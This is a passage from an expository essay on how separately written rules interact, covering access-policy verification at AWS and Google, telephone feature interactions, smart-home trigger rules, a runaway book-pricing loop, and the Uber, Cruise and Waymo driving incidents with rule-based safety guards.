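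The formulas also give each request a single principal, the person or group making it, so they leave out a student who is also a teaching assistant. If the engine treated that person as both, Y would refuse them the answers but X would not, so Y would no longer allow everything that X allows.

Missing information can make a policy more permissive too. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue that is supposed to accept messages from only one source. One way of writing the condition tests the source only if the request names one, so anyone can send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. Zelkova has a built-in check for this. Boston's aspirin rule failed similarly because it treated an empty list of drugs as information about the patient.

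### Speed, and policies that combine

Policies can contain patterns such as "any file whose name begins with Exam". These patterns make comparing policies PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If none finishes in time, it returns "unknown".

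When Backes and colleagues wrote their paper, people and programs used Zelkova a few million to tens of millions of times a day. The figure is now about a billion, according to Torlak's *SymCert* (2026). Torlak, who works at AWS, also notes that Zelkova is sound but not complete. If it proves that a policy blocks outsiders, the policy does block them, but a violation it reports may occasionally be a false alarm.

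Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but several policies can apply to one request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving two AWS customers. A role called Ace, in account 111, tries to read from a storage bucket called Photo, in account 222.

| Case | Policy on the bucket | Policy on Ace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | permits account 111 | none | deny |
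| B | none | permits reading Photo | deny |
| C | permits account 111 | permits reading Photo | allow |

In case C, the bucket's policy alone doesn't permit Ace, because it names only the account. But by permitting the account, the bucket's owner lets the account's administrator pass that access on. A tool that analysed the two policies separately and required both to permit Ace would therefore wrongly report that Ace has no access. The owner may not know of Ace and can't tell from the bucket's policy who can read the photos.

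Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how the engine combines policies, including this kind of delegation. They generated about 1,500 tests that varied the combination of policy types and whether each policy allowed or denied the request, and the model matched the real engine on all of them. The team also wrote a version from AWS's public documentation. It missed two edge cases, so customers who had followed the documentation carefully could have misjudged what their policies did. AWS then corrected the documentation. The tool handles about two million requests a week and answers 99% of them within 349 milliseconds.

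### What AWS has proved about Cedar

Cedar is a newer language that AWS designed with such analysis in mind. It refuses requests by default, lets any "forbid" rule override every "permit" rule, and gives the same result whatever order the rules are in (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). The last property prevents mistakes like Cloudflare's, where a change of order changed the outcome, but a forbid rule can still mask a permit rule.

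AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how this can happen when someone merely tidies up a policy. A photo-sharing service has one rule that lets people view photos if they own them, or if the photos are ordinary image files and not private. A developer splits it into three:

- Rule 1: permit owners to view their photos.
- Rule 2: permit everyone to view image files.
- Rule 3: forbid anyone to view private photos.

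The new version is easier to read, and each rule restates part of the old one. But the analysis tool reports that it is less permissive, because Rule 3 stops owners from viewing their own private photos. With O for "owner", I for "image file" and P for "private", the two policies are:

Old: O ∨ (I ∧ ¬P)

New: (O ∨ I) ∧ ¬P

These have the same structure as the hospital's first-match and deny-overrides formulas, and they differ from each other when O ∧ P is true. AWS fixes the problem by dropping Rule 3 and adding "unless the photo is private" to Rule 2. The tool then proves that the old and new policies are equivalent, but it would also have done so if both had contained the same mistake.

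AWS's proofs cover models of Cedar written in the proof language Lean, while most users run a separate program written in Rust. AWS therefore slightly overstates the case when it writes that the proofs ensure the analysis matches how policies behave in production.

| Part of Cedar | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|
| Rules for combining permits and forbids | proofs about the Lean model |
| Validator's guarantee against type errors | proofs about the Lean model |
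| Translation of policies into formulas | proofs about the Lean model |
| Rust program that makes the decisions | random tests against the Lean model |
| Parser, which reads the policy text | unit tests and random tests, with no Lean model |
| SMT solver | none from these proofs, which assume it is correct |

Disselkoen and colleagues describe running each test for six hours a day, which for most tests generates millions of inputs. By 2024 the proofs had uncovered 4 bugs and the tests another 21. Eight of the 21 came from tests of the parser and the formatter, which tidies the layout of policies. Testing was clearly necessary, but the proofs caught at least one bug that would have been hard to find by testing, in which the model of the validator could run forever.

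In the 2024 Cedar paper, translating and solving a comparison took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Torlak later tested a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. Questions took a median of under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The largest example has only 15 policies, so these times don't show how long the tool would take with thousands. The tool found unintended shadowing and redundancy in three of the eight applications. Eight applications are too few to estimate a rate, and redundancy may do no harm. But developers wrote these small policies as examples for others to follow, so larger ones probably contain similar oversights.

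### Who ought to have access

A comparison needs a second policy or a stated property, and somebody has to supply it. Google released a similar tool in August 2026 for rules written in its Common Expression Language, partly to check policies that AI agents write. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example that uses first match to decide which programs may run on a company's servers. In simplified form, the rules are:

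- Rule 1: IF the program has special privileges AND will run in production, THEN admit it.
- Rule 2: IF an administrator is asking OR the request has approval, THEN admit it.
- Rule 3: Otherwise, refuse it.

An author might have added Rule 1 to single out the riskiest programs for extra care, but the rule exempts them from the checks in Rule 2. The tool finds this because someone has specified that any unapproved request from a non-administrator must fail. It returns a counterexample in which a person who belongs to no groups submits a privileged program bound for production without approval.

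But the property uses a field marked "has approval" as a proxy for a competent person's review of the request. If another program set that field automatically, the corrected rules would pass the check and still admit dangerous programs.

Most AWS customers don't have the skills to write such properties. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes a service that instead works out who has access, then asks the customer which access is intentional. This is easier because a customer can recognise an unfamiliar account in a list without having thought to forbid it. The customer still has to read the list carefully and know what each outsider should be able to see.

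AWS also automatically checks that a policy doesn't give access to the public, which required defining "public" precisely enough for a solver. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as extracting the accounts, networks and users that a policy trusts. A policy counts as public if anyone outside this small set has access, or if it allows more than a fixed number of internet addresses. This catches a careless wildcard, but a policy that gives medical records to one wrong company passes, because one company isn't the public.

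Some practitioners who built their own simplified version of Zelkova argued in a conference talk, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, that access policies probably don't need formal guarantees. They are partly right, because a simple search for overly broad rules would catch many crude errors like the ones Wool counted. But such a search wouldn't reveal that a photo's owner had lost access to it, or that Ace could read the bucket, because both results come from rules that look harmless on their own.

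A solver can detect that first match and deny overrides give different results when a doctor's own father is the patient, but it can't determine which result is right. Deny overrides protects the father's privacy, but if the doctor is the only one on duty that night, the hospital may prefer to allow access and review it in the morning. Neither original rule provides for that, so the staff would have to write a new one.

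## Loops between rule sets written by different people

A hospital can settle a conflict between two of its own rules by writing a third. But rule sets often belong to different people, who can't read or change one another's rules. These rule sets can still interact through anything that each one responds to and changes, such as a published price, a telephone call or the temperature of a room.

### A $23 million book about flies

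In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, reports that used copies started at $35.54, while two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy for well over a million dollars. The prices kept rising, and from the figures he worked out the rules behind them:

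- Profnath's rule: once a day, set the price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's price.
- Bordeebook's rule: when profnath's price changes, set the price to 1.270589 times profnath's price.

Each rule makes commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract an order. It would have had to buy the book elsewhere to fill that order, so it needed to charge more than profnath.

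Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. If bordeebook's price starts at b₀, then after n rounds it is:

bₙ = b₀ × 1.2684ⁿ

At one round a day, the price doubled about every three days. Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds took it to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. From there, the same two rules would have brought the price back to $23.7 million in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

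If one seller sets its price at r times the other's, and the other sets its price at s times the first's, prices grow without limit when rs > 1, stay constant when rs = 1, and shrink towards zero when rs < 1. Neither seller could calculate rs without knowing the other's factor. Searching either seller's rule base for circular rules would also have found nothing, because the loop passed through Amazon's listings.

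Eisen remarks that neither algorithm had a "sanity check" on its prices. A cap in either one would have stopped the loop. A $200 cap on profnath's price would have kept bordeebook's from passing $254.12, and the same cap on bordeebook's price would have kept profnath's from passing $199.66. But a cap doesn't help when prices spiral downwards. Two sellers who each charged 0.9983 times the other's price would halve their prices in about 204 rounds, and one of them would need a minimum price to stop the fall.

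The book loop probably did little harm, since buyers could still get a used copy for $35.54.

### A forwarded call to a blocked number

Telephone companies met this problem earlier. Computer-controlled exchanges let them sell "features", optional additions to the basic service such as call forwarding. According to *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), different developers usually add features at different times and test each one in isolation. Engineers call it a feature interaction when one feature changes how another behaves. Driver-assistance functions that share a car's brakes can interact in the same way.

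Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, gives an example that involves a parent, a child and the child's friend (Zave (1995), in *Secrets of call forwarding*). Two rules apply:

- The parent's rule: IF someone at home dials a number on the blocked list, THEN refuse the call.
- The friend's rule: IF a call arrives at the friend's phone, THEN forward it to another number.

A parent blocks a number, but the child's friend forwards calls to it. The child can then reach the blocked number by dialling the friend, whose own number isn't blocked. The parent's rule uses the dialled number to identify who will answer, which doesn't work when calls are forwarded.

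Zave argues that the network should refuse the call if the blocked number appears anywhere on its route. She also considers a parent who only wants to avoid large phone bills and might not mind the call, because the friend's parents would pay the extra charges. So the right outcome depends on why the parent blocked the number, which the rule doesn't record.

Engineers can look for such interactions before a feature goes into service. Calder and colleagues describe a common formal definition, in which two features F₁ and F₂ interact if each satisfies its own requirement but the combination doesn't satisfy both:

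F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ φ₁ ∧ φ₂

Here ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⊕ means "combined with". In the example, φ₁ is the requirement that the home phone never connects to the blocked number, and φ₂ is the requirement that every call to the friend's phone reaches that number. When the child calls the friend, no telephone system can satisfy both.

Calder and colleagues found about four publications on formal methods for every one on methods that work during calls. Most tests of formal methods used interactions researchers already knew about. These tests show that formal methods can describe the problem, but they are much weaker evidence that the methods find new cases. Entrants in two contests did, however, find some unexpected interactions.

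The alternative is to detect an interaction while a call is in progress. In *Online Detection of Feature Interactions of CPL Services*, Wang, Xu and Reiff-Marganiec describe a program that does this for internet telephony. In Zave's example, it would work as follows:

1. It reads the parent's rule and records "home phone to blocked number" as a forbidden connection.
2. It observes the connection that results from forwarding the call.
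3. It reports an interaction, because the resulting connection is on the forbidden list.

The program also detects forwarding loops by checking whether forwarding has led back to the original connection. It found a conflict between screening and forwarding in an open-source telephone system. It handles only features on a single server, assumes that a call involves at most two features, and needs access to the subscribers' rules.

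Once a program has detected an interaction, the system needs a way to handle the call. One option is a priority list, where only the highest-priority feature that applies takes effect. Zave objects that such a list can't deal with a call that several people forward in turn, or apply one person's screening to a number produced by another person's forwarding. Another option is for programs representing the features to negotiate, but she doubts that this settles what the features ought to do. Many systems end the call. Calder and colleagues defend this because a single call is cheap, and a cleverer solution might take longer and still confuse the callers. Stopping whatever is in progress in a chemical reactor, by contrast, could be disastrous.

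Telephone features can form loops too. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes an office worker whose phone forwards calls to a service that sends them on to wherever she is. When her personal data places her in the office, the service sends the call back to the office phone, which forwards it again. In another example, Alice and Bob both use a feature that waits until two phones are free and then calls both. Each copy of the feature calls at about the same moment, fails to reach both people, and tries again after the same delay. Both phones are free between attempts, but Alice and Bob never get to talk. A random delay in either copy would probably solve this.

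Zave also stresses that some interactions are useful. A doctor who phones a patient from home can display a professional number instead of the home one. If the patient calls that number back, another feature can forward the call to wherever the doctor is by then. A tool that banned all interactions would prevent this one too.

### If this, then that

Home automation services let people who can't program write rules of the form "if this happens, do that". IFTTT, whose name abbreviates "if this, then that", is one of the best known. In 2019, Wang, Datta and colleagues, in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, classified the ways in which such rules interact. Most of these examples are theirs, in simplified form:

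| Interaction | First rule | Second rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct chaining | IF there is motion, unlock the door | IF the door unlocks, text the owner | motion leads to a text |
| Chaining through the surroundings | IF the owner comes home, turn on the heater | IF the room is hot, open the window | the heater opens the window |
| Opposed actions | IF there is motion, turn on the lights | IF a light comes on, turn off the lights | the lights go straight off |
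| Loop | IF the calendar gets an appointment, phone the owner | IF the owner misses a call, add an appointment | endless calls and appointments |
| Bypassed condition | IF it is above 30 degrees AND the owner is home, open the window | IF it is above 30 degrees, open the window | the window opens in an empty house |
| Blocked condition | IF there is motion at the door AND the alarm is armed, notify the owner | IF there is motion at the door, disarm the alarm | the notification may never come |

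Their classification also includes duplicated actions, which are harmless if both rules turn on a lamp but dangerous if both inject a medicine.

In one combination they found, a rule keeps a burglar alarm armed from 10 a.m. until the owner's phone connects to the home Wi-Fi, using the connection as a sign that the owner is home. Another rule turns the Wi-Fi off at 9:55. The phone then can't connect, so the alarm is armed even when the owner is in the house.

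The team built a tool called iRuler to find such combinations. It models each device's state, the time, and conditions such as the temperature of each room, then combines an SMT solver with model checking to search for harmful sequences up to a fixed length. IFTTT doesn't reveal how its services work internally, so iRuler first infers which actions can trigger which rules by comparing their written descriptions. Assuming that any action could set off any trigger in the same service gave 6,637 links, many of them false. The version of iRuler that missed the fewest real links eliminated 72% of the false ones and missed about 9% of the real ones. These rates probably overstate the tool's accuracy, because the team calculated them partly on services it had used to train the tool.

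The team collected 315,393 rules that people and companies had published on IFTTT by October 2018. Users' own selections are private, so the team combined these rules into invented sets of 2 to 60, with 50 trials at each size. In one version, popular rules were more likely to appear together, and 66% of those sets had at least one potentially harmful interaction.

The 66% figure depends on which rule set sizes the team chose, because larger sets had more interactions, so it doesn't estimate the share of homes with a problem. The most common interaction was duplication, which is often harmless. The team also assumed that an action triggers another rule whenever it could, although conditions that IFTTT keeps private might prevent this. But the team may have missed other interactions, because it couldn't check whether those private conditions were bypassed or blocked.

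A second test, closer to real use, treated all the rules one person had published as that person's rule set. About one in five people with at least 10 rules had some that interacted in a way other than duplication, but nobody knows whether they ever ran all those rules at once.

Later work suggests that iRuler's list was incomplete. Yu and Liu (2021) accounted for details such as delays between a trigger and its action, identified nine new types of interaction, and confirmed them on two commercial platforms. For example, suppose one rule unlocks the door when a resident arrives and another locks it when the resident leaves. If the resident comes home only briefly, a delayed "unlock" command could arrive after the "lock" command and leave the empty house unlocked. Confirming these interactions on real platforms shows that they can occur, but not how many households they affect.

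### Remedies when nobody sees all the rules

Checking rules before installation works best if one person or program has all of them. *AutoIoT* (2024) describes a system that comes close to this. It uses a language model to write a home's rules as a set, based on photographs of the devices, their manuals and the user's wishes. The system aims to produce a set without conflicts, but a relative could still add a rule later or set a schedule in the heater's own app. *TAPFixer* (2024), which presents a tool for detecting and repairing harmful interactions, notes that keeping the whole set safe is especially hard when several family members share a system.

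People who know only their own rules can still check them against anything the others might do by letting every outside input take any value, as the Finnish analysts did with plant measurements. Bordeebook could have used a solver to check whether its price could ever exceed $1,000. The solver would have found that it could if profnath charged $800. If bordeebook's rule had included a $1,000 cap, the solver would have proved that the price couldn't exceed it, whatever profnath did. Similarly, a homeowner who didn't know that anyone had automated the heater could discover that the window might open in an empty house.

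Priorities work only if something receives both commands. A home's central controller can rank "lock the door at night" above "unlock the door when there is motion" if both commands pass through it. The two booksellers had no shared controller, although Amazon could see both prices and could have imposed a limit. Priorities also don't help with the heater and the window, because "turn on the heater" and "open the window" aren't competing commands.

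Limits applied while the rules are running require the least knowledge of other people's rules. A maximum of three automatic calls an hour would control the calendar loop, and a maximum number of forwards would end the office worker's. Such limits are useful when competitors keep their rules secret, and Calder and colleagues report that only run-time methods can deal with services from different telephone providers. But a limit on repetition works only after some repetition has occurred, and a burglar could get in the first time the heater causes the window to open. To prevent that, the window's own controller would have to block any command to open when nobody is home, regardless of which rule sent it.

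Owners can also share facts without sharing their rules. In Zave's solution for the blocked number, the parent never needs to see the friend's forwarding rule, but the network must have information about the call's whole route. Some forwarding features destroy this information. In one of Zave's examples, Carol blocks calls from Alice, but Alice calls Bob, whose phone forwards the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's. Carol's phone rings because the call seems to come from Bob.

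Preserving the original addresses would fix this but could expose someone with a good reason to hide. Zave describes a man who uses an anonymous email address to write to a woman. A forwarding service passes her messages to his real address. When he goes on holiday, his automatic reply goes straight to her from that address and reveals who he is.

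## Driving systems that combine learned perception with fixed rules

Sharing facts instead of rules helps only if the facts are right. In an automated vehicle, many of the facts come from a learned model, which can misidentify what is on the road and whose output can change several times in a few seconds. The vehicle then applies fixed rules to that output. This makes it a hybrid AI system, in which a learned model and explicit rules jointly determine behaviour.

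A typical driving system works in four stages:

1. Perception detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), tracks them, and classifies them, for example as vehicles or pedestrians.
2. Prediction estimates where each object will go.
3. Planning chooses a path and a speed that avoid the predicted paths.
4. Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

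Learned models do most of the perception and often the prediction. Fixed rules mostly cover unusual situations, such as an emergency, a collision or a traffic light without power. Perception is more likely to fail in these situations, so the rules often depend on the least reliable information.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In simplified form, the system followed these rules:

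- Rule 1: IF an object's classification changes, THEN ignore its earlier positions when predicting its path.
- Rule 2: IF an object is a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, THEN expect it to travel along that lane.
- Rule 3: IF an object is of unknown type ("other"), THEN treat it as stationary.
- Rule 4: IF avoiding a collision would take very hard or sudden braking, THEN hold off braking for one second.
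- Rule 5: IF the collision is still unavoidable after that second, THEN sound an alarm and slow down gradually.
- Rule 6: IF Uber's system is driving, THEN switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
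| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two predictions | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | Rule 4 holds off braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | Rule 5 sounds the alarm |

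The system made a perception error by never classifying her as a pedestrian. But it had detected an object in a series of positions that led across the road, and Rule 1 discarded those positions each time the label changed. Rule 1 is partly reasonable, because a track recorded for an object labeled as a car may not fit once the label changes to bicycle. The rule does little harm when labels rarely change, but here they changed so often that the system repeatedly went back to treating a moving person as stationary.

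The lost prediction probably did more harm than the one-second delay. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under these limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. According to the NTSB's data, the car was about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact, so it could have stopped just in time if the system had predicted that the pedestrian would keep crossing. By the time Rule 4 applied, the car was only about 21 metres away. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph, but with the limit on build-up, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

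Uber introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over. But it gave the operator no warning when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

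Volvo's emergency braking might also have saved the pedestrian. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching the system off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to rank braking commands from two systems. Rule 6 prevented both problems but also removed a layer of protection.

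Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid the collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

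### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped within two seconds. It then drove on for about 6 metres, dragging her underneath.

The root-cause analysis that Cruise (2024) published came from Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. In simplified form, these were the rules:

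- Rule 1: IF the car hits a person head-on, THEN make an emergency stop.
- Rule 2: IF the car hits a person with its side, THEN stop in the outermost lane.
- Rule 3: IF the car has a serious enough malfunction, THEN stop immediately.

Rule 2 is reasonable after a glancing collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. But the pedestrian was lying on the road, and just before the impact the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system lost track of her true position and recorded a side impact, so it applied Rule 2 instead of Rule 1.

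The car was already in the outermost lane. With a correct map, that position would have satisfied Rule 2, but the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the system moved the car to look for a better place. Both errors, the misplaced impact and the faulty map, were necessary to produce the dragging.

The pedestrian's label didn't affect this response, because Cruise's rules treated every object as a person unless it was a motor vehicle or similarly large. This avoided the dependence on labels that had been so damaging in Tempe, but the rules still depended on where the impact had occurred. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

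Rule 3 eventually stopped the car, more or less by accident. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, which made one rear wheel turn differently from the others, and the system treated the mismatch as a malfunction. As in the batch reactors, the right safe state depended on the situation, but Cruise's system applied its rules for pulling over or stopping without reliable information about whether anyone was under the car.

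Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian either, but that an attentive one would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. It also found that the planner had compared its own path with those of the pedestrian and the other car, but did not check whether those two might collide.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state said the company had not disclosed that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In November 2023 Cruise recalled its vehicles to change the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. Staying still is a better default because a car that waits unnecessarily usually does less harm than one that moves with somebody underneath. But waiting can also cause problems, especially when hundreds of cars do it at once.

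### Hundreds of cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, followed two sensible rules:

- Rule 1: IF a traffic light is dark, THEN treat the junction as a four-way stop.
- Rule 2: IF it is unclear whether to proceed, THEN ask a remote assistant and wait for the answer.

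The cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They were largely correct in perceiving the lights as dark. But at about 5 p.m. the cars began to send far more requests than usual, and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Rule 2 depends on someone answering promptly. That is a safe assumption when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once. As an invented example, suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait seven and a half minutes. An engineer who checked the rules in one car would find nothing wrong,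 because the delay comes from the combined requests of the whole fleet.

In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total overstates the effect of the two rules because it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and by other drivers. It also doesn't show how many streets were blocked.

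Waymo told the regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that San Francisco's dispatchers had to call Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that at least one caller waited 53 minutes. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

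Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about each car alone, but Waymo had written the confirmation rule when its fleet was smaller, and the rule became risky as the fleet grew.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region no longer need to send requests about dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check during a blackout, when junctions are unusually chaotic.

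Remote assistants can also answer promptly but incorrectly. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. The rule that let a person overrule the car's decision to stop produced the violation. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already recalled its vehicles in December after they illegally passed school buses at least 19 times (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026).

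Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 taxis in June 2026 because they could drive past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out. In November the company paused its Bay Area service after cars stalled on flooded streets (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). These incidents are consistent with routines that didn't fit the conditions, but they aren't evidence that rules interacted.

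### Searching for interactions in simulation

The brake module in Uber's Volvo couldn't rank two braking commands. Driver-assistance functions in ordinary cars can conflict in a similar way. For example, cruise control may command acceleration to keep up with traffic while another function commands braking because a pedestrian is near the road. If the rule that combines these commands selects the wrong one, the car can hit someone.

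*Testing autonomous cars for feature interaction failures using many-objective search* (Ben Abdessalem et al., 2018) describes an automated search for such failures. This type of search runs driving scenarios in a simulator and scores how close each one came to several failures, such as hitting a pedestrian or running a stop sign. It keeps the scenarios that came closest, changes details like the pedestrian's speed, and runs them again. This finds rare combinations of conditions much faster than choosing scenarios at random if scenarios that nearly fail tend to resemble ones that do. Unlike model checking, it can't prove that no failure exists.

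A follow-up study turned to repairing these failures automatically. Researchers have also extended the search from functions within a car to several cars at once. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) note that common methods test a single automated vehicle in traffic whose behaviour the tester sets. Their tool, EVITA, searches for scenarios that are as simple as possible but in which several automated vehicles interact in varied ways. They report that it finds dangerous scenarios that current methods miss. A tool like this could plausibly find a few taxis blocking one another, but it would find Waymo's queue only if the simulation also included the remote assistants.

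### Rules as limits on throttle, brake and steering

Developers can add a guard instead of trying to find every bad combination in advance. A guard is a rule-based component that checks each action a learned model proposes and allows, changes or blocks it. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) built a guard for TFv6, a learned model that turns sensor data directly into driving commands, and left the model unchanged.

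Each command has a steering value and a speed value u, which runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). Five rules each produce one limit. Four set the highest u that the guard will allow, because of an obstacle on the planned path, the speed limit, a red light or a pedestrian. The fifth restricts steering more tightly as the car goes faster. The guard then chooses the allowed command closest to the proposed one. For u, this amounts to taking the lowest value:

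u = min(u₀, g_obstacle, g_speed, g_red, g_pedestrian)

Here u₀ is the model's proposal and each g is a limit. The limit for a red light starts from the highest speed at which the car can still stop in the available distance d, if it brakes at a rate a:

v_stop = √(2ad)

Suppose the car is travelling at 12 metres per second, the stop line is 10 metres away, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Then v_stop is 10 metres per second, so the car is going 2 metres per second too fast. The guard divides the difference by a scaling constant, so if that constant is 5, the limit is (10 − 12)/5 = −0.4. If the model proposes a throttle of 0.3 and the speed-limit rule allows 0.2, the guard takes the lowest of the three values, −0.4, and applies the brake at 0.4.

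This design avoids rule conflicts on speed because every rule can only lower the maximum, and full braking always satisfies all four. A stricter limit may mask a looser one, but this is harmless because a command that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. The drawback is that no rule can require the car to keep moving, for example to clear a railway crossing.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in a simulator on 100 pairs of short routes, running each three times. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one uses objects and layouts like those in the model's training and the other uses unfamiliar ones.

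| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with the layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard clearly helped in unfamiliar scenes and made results slightly worse in familiar ones. Its effect on pedestrians is less certain than the halved rate suggests, because in 300 runs these percentages would mean 19 collisions without the guard and 9 with it. The results without the guard also came from a public leaderboard, so the two sets of runs weren't made side by side.

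The guard's limits hold whatever command the model proposes, and an engineer could prove this by letting u₀ take any value. The same approach fails for perception because, if the model may report anything, the solver will immediately find a case in which a pedestrian is in the road and the model reports that the road is empty. The guard relies on detections, a map of the scene and a planned path that all come from the model it is supposed to check. These are proxy signals, and they can be misleading, as an aircraft's squat switch can.

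Radar gives the guard some independence, because one channel reacts to any solid object on the planned path without needing a label. That would have been useful in Tempe, where the labels kept changing. However, the pedestrian was in the next lane, outside that path, until shortly before the impact, and the guard's pedestrian rule would have needed a label that Uber's system never gave her. The guard also checks a narrower area for obstacles when the model plans to steer around one, so that it doesn't block a useful manoeuvre. Uber's system planned such a manoeuvre 1.5 seconds before the impact, and a guard like this one might have narrowed its check to allow it. The system calculated 0.3 seconds later that the manoeuvre was impossible.

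The guard also can't plan a better route. In one simulated case, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only keep the car stopped until time ran out. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that driving tests should treat a cautious stop as categorically different from a collision. That distinction is reasonable for a single car in a simulator, but a stop in a real street can hold up an ambulance. A test that counts every stop as harmless would have missed what went wrong during San Francisco's power cut.

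## Rule-based guards on language-model agents

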